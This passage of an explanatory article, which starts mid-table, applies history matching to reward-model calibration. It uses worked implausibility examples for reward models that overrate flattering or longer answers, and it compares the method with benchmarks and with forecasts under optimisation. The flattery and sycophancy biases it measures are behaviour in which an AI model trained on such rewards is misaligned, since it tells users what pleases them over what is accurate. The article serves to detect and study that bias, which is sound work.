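| Standard deviation of discrepancy | A on length | B on flattery | C on flattery | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | none |
| 0.03 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 | C |
| 0.06 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | B and C, and A unless flattery rules it out |

Only C survives if the discrepancy is between about 0.018 and 0.045. If it is zero, no model survives, and the developer would face the same question as the CanAM4 researchers about whether the model or the stated discrepancy is wrong.

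### What a second wave would do

The developer would now train C and a few dozen other reward models at nearby settings, then fit new emulators to that region alone. Suppose this halves the emulator's standard deviation to 0.01. If C's flattery rate turns out to be 0.22 in the new runs instead of 0.20, its implausibility rises to 3.2 and C is ruled out. If the rate stays at 0.20, the implausibility is 2.7 and C is kept.

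At a rate of 0.20, even a perfect emulator would raise the score only to 2.8, so money would be better spent on expert judgments than on training runs. Increasing the expert choices from 225 to 900 would halve the observation's standard deviation and, with the improved emulator, put C just above the cutoff. The wave might also reveal a setting near C with a much lower flattery rate, which would be more useful.

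Reward models trained with the same settings also differ from one another. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, recommend repeated runs for simulators with random outputs. They ran each of their 30 initial settings 10 times and had the emulator predict both the average output and the random variation around it. Reward models seem to need the same treatment. Across five seeds, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' reward models on one part of a benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points with ordinary training and 2.5 points after reweighting.

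That many runs would take a lot of compute with a large network, but smaller networks may be enough for the early waves. Wang and colleagues calculated their weights on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the same weights also reduced bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion.

### Setting the discrepancy in advance

Anyone who knows the predictions could choose a discrepancy that gives the answer they want, so the developer should write the value down first. Three checks on the human judgments can help:

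- Repeat the ratings with new raters on another day. The observation variance already covers ordinary sampling error, so only variation beyond that counts.
- Reword the instructions in several reasonable ways, and record how much the choice rates move.
- Ask another panel of experts to review a sample with more time, and see how far their rate is from 10%.

If these checks gave standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, and the three effects were independent, the total standard deviation would be √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. A consistent shift, however, should change the target. If slower, more careful experts choose the flattering answer 7% of the time, the developer should probably aim for 7% rather than just widen the margin around 10%.

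The weakness of this recipe is that all three checks measure uncertainty about the target. They don't measure the model's failure to capture patterns of judgment that this kind of reward model can't reproduce at any setting. Estimating the resulting error would take internal discrepancy experiments, such as trying larger networks or different starting models.

In their predator-prey example, Goldstein and colleagues sensibly began with a deliberately cautious discrepancy of 15% of the output, which reduced 750 runs to 60. They then studied the discrepancy in detail and found it was substantially smaller than 15%, so the first pass had not risked discarding good settings. The reward model developer could similarly start at 0.06 and move to 0.03 only if the checks supported it.

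### Choosing behaviours

A behaviour is useful for history matching if the human rate is observable and the reward model's rate changes with the training settings. It should also isolate one feature as far as possible, as the benchmark RM-Bench does for style. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse answers. Each set of three has a short answer, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting, so a developer can compare better and worse answers when their styles match or when style favours the worse one.

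*BiasReducer* (2026) takes further candidates from another benchmark, JudgeBiasBench: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. It also builds a new test from Chatbot Arena votes, keeping only pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. This is a reasonable way to find reward models that overrate length and formatting, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. A history match would therefore need the discarded pairs too.

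The developer also has to decide whose judgment to match. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, although the longer and shorter answers also differ in quality. If the developer regards a preference for length as a mistake, the target for equally good answers drops from 55% to 50%. B's implausibility on length would then be 3.4, and length alone would rule it out. Ordinary raters may be a poor source of judgments about flattery, since they chose the more flattering answer about half the time in experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

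A badly posed test can also make a reward model look worse than it is. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, paired descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. One large reward model scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs, but in 99.6% when they added an explicit instruction to the prompt. A developer who matched the model to the original prompts would have tuned it to the format of a question.

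Matching one behaviour at a time is also risky. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards others. It would be safer to match several behaviours at once and hold out a few more to check the reward models that are not ruled out.

### Good averages, bad answers

Suppose that most people choose the longer answer in 55 of 100 pairs, and a reward model scores the longer answer higher in 60. The model and the majority could disagree on as few as 5 pairs or as many as 85, even though the totals are close.

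Bharadwaj and colleagues found this problem in real reward models. On average, the models chose list-formatted answers as often as people did and flattering answers slightly less often. Yet they disagreed with the human majority on 12.6% of the list pairs and 40.6% of the flattery pairs. A history match that compared only average rates could have passed the models on both behaviours.

Errors can also cancel between topics. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested how often Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, preferred a sentence that contradicted a stereotype to one that fitted it. Their results work out to 49% overall, which looks neutral, but 36% for gender and 60% for religion.

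The developer could add the rate for each topic, and the rate of disagreement on single pairs, to the list of outputs to match. This helps, but smaller groups give less precise observations. The religion result rests on only 78 pairs, so its standard deviation is almost 0.06. Every extra output also adds another chance of rejecting a good reward model by accident. History matching with a few dozen outputs will still miss some bad answers.

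### Errors that survivors share

If the second wave left 20 acceptable reward models, their agreement on a new question would be weak evidence, because related models share errors. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, 12 significantly favoured the sentence that fitted a gender stereotype, and none significantly favoured the opposite. Matching on length and flattery would not remove this error, because neither behaviour depends on it.

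The observations can have the same fault. If the 55% comes from the same kind of raters who labelled the training data, a good match can't reveal those raters' mistakes. The flattery target is better in this respect because it comes from experts, but it covers only flattery.

### When the answers change

Optimisation is a more serious problem because it changes the answers being scored. People may choose the longer of two good answers 55% of the time when it is a little longer, but much less often when it is five times as long.

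Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a partial remedy. They use items that several people have rated to forecast how much human-rated quality will improve when optimisation favours high-scoring items. With d as the KL divergence from the original distribution, their forecast is

gain ≈ A√d + Bd.

A is √2 times the correlation between the reward and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B describes how the gain bends as optimisation favours high-scoring items more strongly. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains. In an invented example with A = 0.5 and B = −0.4, the forecast gain at d = 0.1 is 0.16 using A alone and 0.12 using both.

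Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate for summaries, translations and stories, and also when GPT-4o supplied the scores.

But they checked the forecasts only up to d = 0.1. Choosing the better of two answers already gives a KL divergence of 0.19 by the usual formula for best-of-n selection. When they trained a language model on preferences, the gain measured by another reward model was about half the theoretical gain at the same divergence. The forecast could help a developer reject a reward model that fails even under light optimisation, but it can't show that a model that passes is safe for reinforcement learning.

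The developer would therefore need to repeat the match during training, with new pairs built from the language model's latest answers. At the precision used in the example, each repetition takes about 850 human and expert choices. Collecting that many is practical a few times in a training run, but probably not after every update.

### Why not just use a benchmark?

Developers have many tests for reward models. *RM-OPD* (2026) used eight public benchmarks, including RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Such tests usually measure how often the reward model picks the answer marked as better. *OSReward* (2026), which covers reward models for AI systems that operate computers, mentions about 90% accuracy as a common working threshold. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

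It isn't clear whether an accuracy of 89.7% should fail a 90% threshold. On a test with 620 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, the standard error at that accuracy is 1.2 percentage points. A threshold could be set to account for this error, but 90% alone doesn't. History matching can't be applied without specifying the uncertainty.

Higher accuracy is also always better, which makes sense when one answer is correct. On a matter of taste, the reward model can err in either direction. If it chose the longer of two equally good answers only 40% of the time, history matching would rule it out with an implausibility of 3.6. The closest equivalent in RewardBench 2 is the questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well on these, a reward model must rank every correct answer above every wrong one without large differences among the correct ones.

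Unlike the history match, RewardBench 2 averages six areas, so a strong result in one can make up for a weak result in another. The reward model with the highest average in the 2025 paper, 84.1, scored only 66.3 on following precise instructions. In the reweighting by Wang and colleagues, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on pairs where style favoured the worse answer and fell by 14.0 where it favoured the better one, but the overall score changed by only 0.4. Accuracy also fell sharply on safety prompts that the model should have answered, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training pairs. The rule that a setting must pass every comparison would have caught a fall like that if the developer had included the behaviour. A benchmark with a minimum score for each area would also have caught it.

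Benchmark scores have, however, predicted how well reward models perform in use. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and average performance was 0.87. The benchmark predicted results from reinforcement learning much less well. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. The link is weaker still for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks and found rank correlations with later performance of 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.03 to 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

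History matching has no such record for reward models, good or bad. It also takes far more computation, since the example needs 40 trained reward models before the first wave, while a benchmark can score an existing one in a single run. A less demanding compromise would be to discard the clearly poor reward models with a benchmark and use history matching for behaviours where the right rate is neither 0% nor 100%.

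A fair trial could start from a collection like the 120 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. Researchers would train one set of language models with the reward models that a history match did not rule out, and another set with those that scored highest on a benchmark. Experts would then judge the answers without knowing which set they came from.
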